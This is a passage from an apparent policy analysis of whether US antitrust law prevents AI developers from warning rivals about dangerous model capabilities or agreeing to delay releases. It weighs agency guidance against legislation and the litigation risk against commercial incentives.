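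Guidance seems to be the better remedy for warnings, and legislation for agreed delays. The agencies could publish a statement next month that a warning about a dangerous capability is lawful if it contains no prices, customers or launch plans. Only Congress could protect an agreed delay from private lawsuits. But putting both protections in one bill means opposition to agreed delays could also block the less controversial protection for warnings. If the whole bill can't pass, its sponsors could keep the clause on exchanging information and drop the one on delays.

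### Whether the law prevents a warning

Just Security calls fear of antitrust law "a central factor" in deterring developers from working together on these risks. It bases this on the companies' public statements and on what their employees say in private, often citing their lawyers. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious lawyers would block almost all contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

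That prediction was too pessimistic about formal channels, because the Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities. Its members are unlikely to have signed it if their lawyers had thought every such exchange illegal. The prediction may still be right about informal contact. Even a legal warning arrives too late if an engineer has to wait three weeks for a lawyer to approve it and the rival launches in two.

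The companies' handling of distillation suggests that commercial interest matters more than the law. They reportedly exchanged information about copiers, which protects their revenue, although doing so was legally at least as risky as sharing a capability warning. No capability warning through the Forum has become public. The comparison is imperfect because warnings may have stayed secret, but antitrust law alone would not explain the difference.

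A rough calculation with invented probabilities supports the same conclusion. Suppose a bare warning has a 2% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $10 million to defend, and the company then has a 2% chance of losing and paying $900 million after the court triples the damages. The expected cost of a lawsuit is $28 million, so the expected legal cost of the warning is 2% of that, or $560,000. If both probabilities were ten times higher, it would be $38 million. The 30-day delay in the earlier example cost Anthropic about $274 million in lost revenue, so a company that expected a warning to delay its launch that long would have a much bigger reason to stay silent than antitrust law.

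If a company could warn its rivals without delaying anything, the legal risk might be one of the stronger reasons not to. The lawyer who approved the warning would be blamed if it led to a lawsuit but would get little credit if it prevented an attack. This risk would affect small developers most, since they have fewer lawyers and are not members of the Forum. Official guidance would help them more than it would help Anthropic or OpenAI.

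Existing US law therefore probably doesn't prevent a warning limited to a model's capabilities, though no court has ruled on one. Company A could give B the result of the virus trial, describe the method well enough for B to repeat it, and add that each company must make its own release decisions. A should leave out its launch date, customers and prices, and should not ask B to wait. If A believes that both releases need to be delayed, it would be safer to make that argument to the government.
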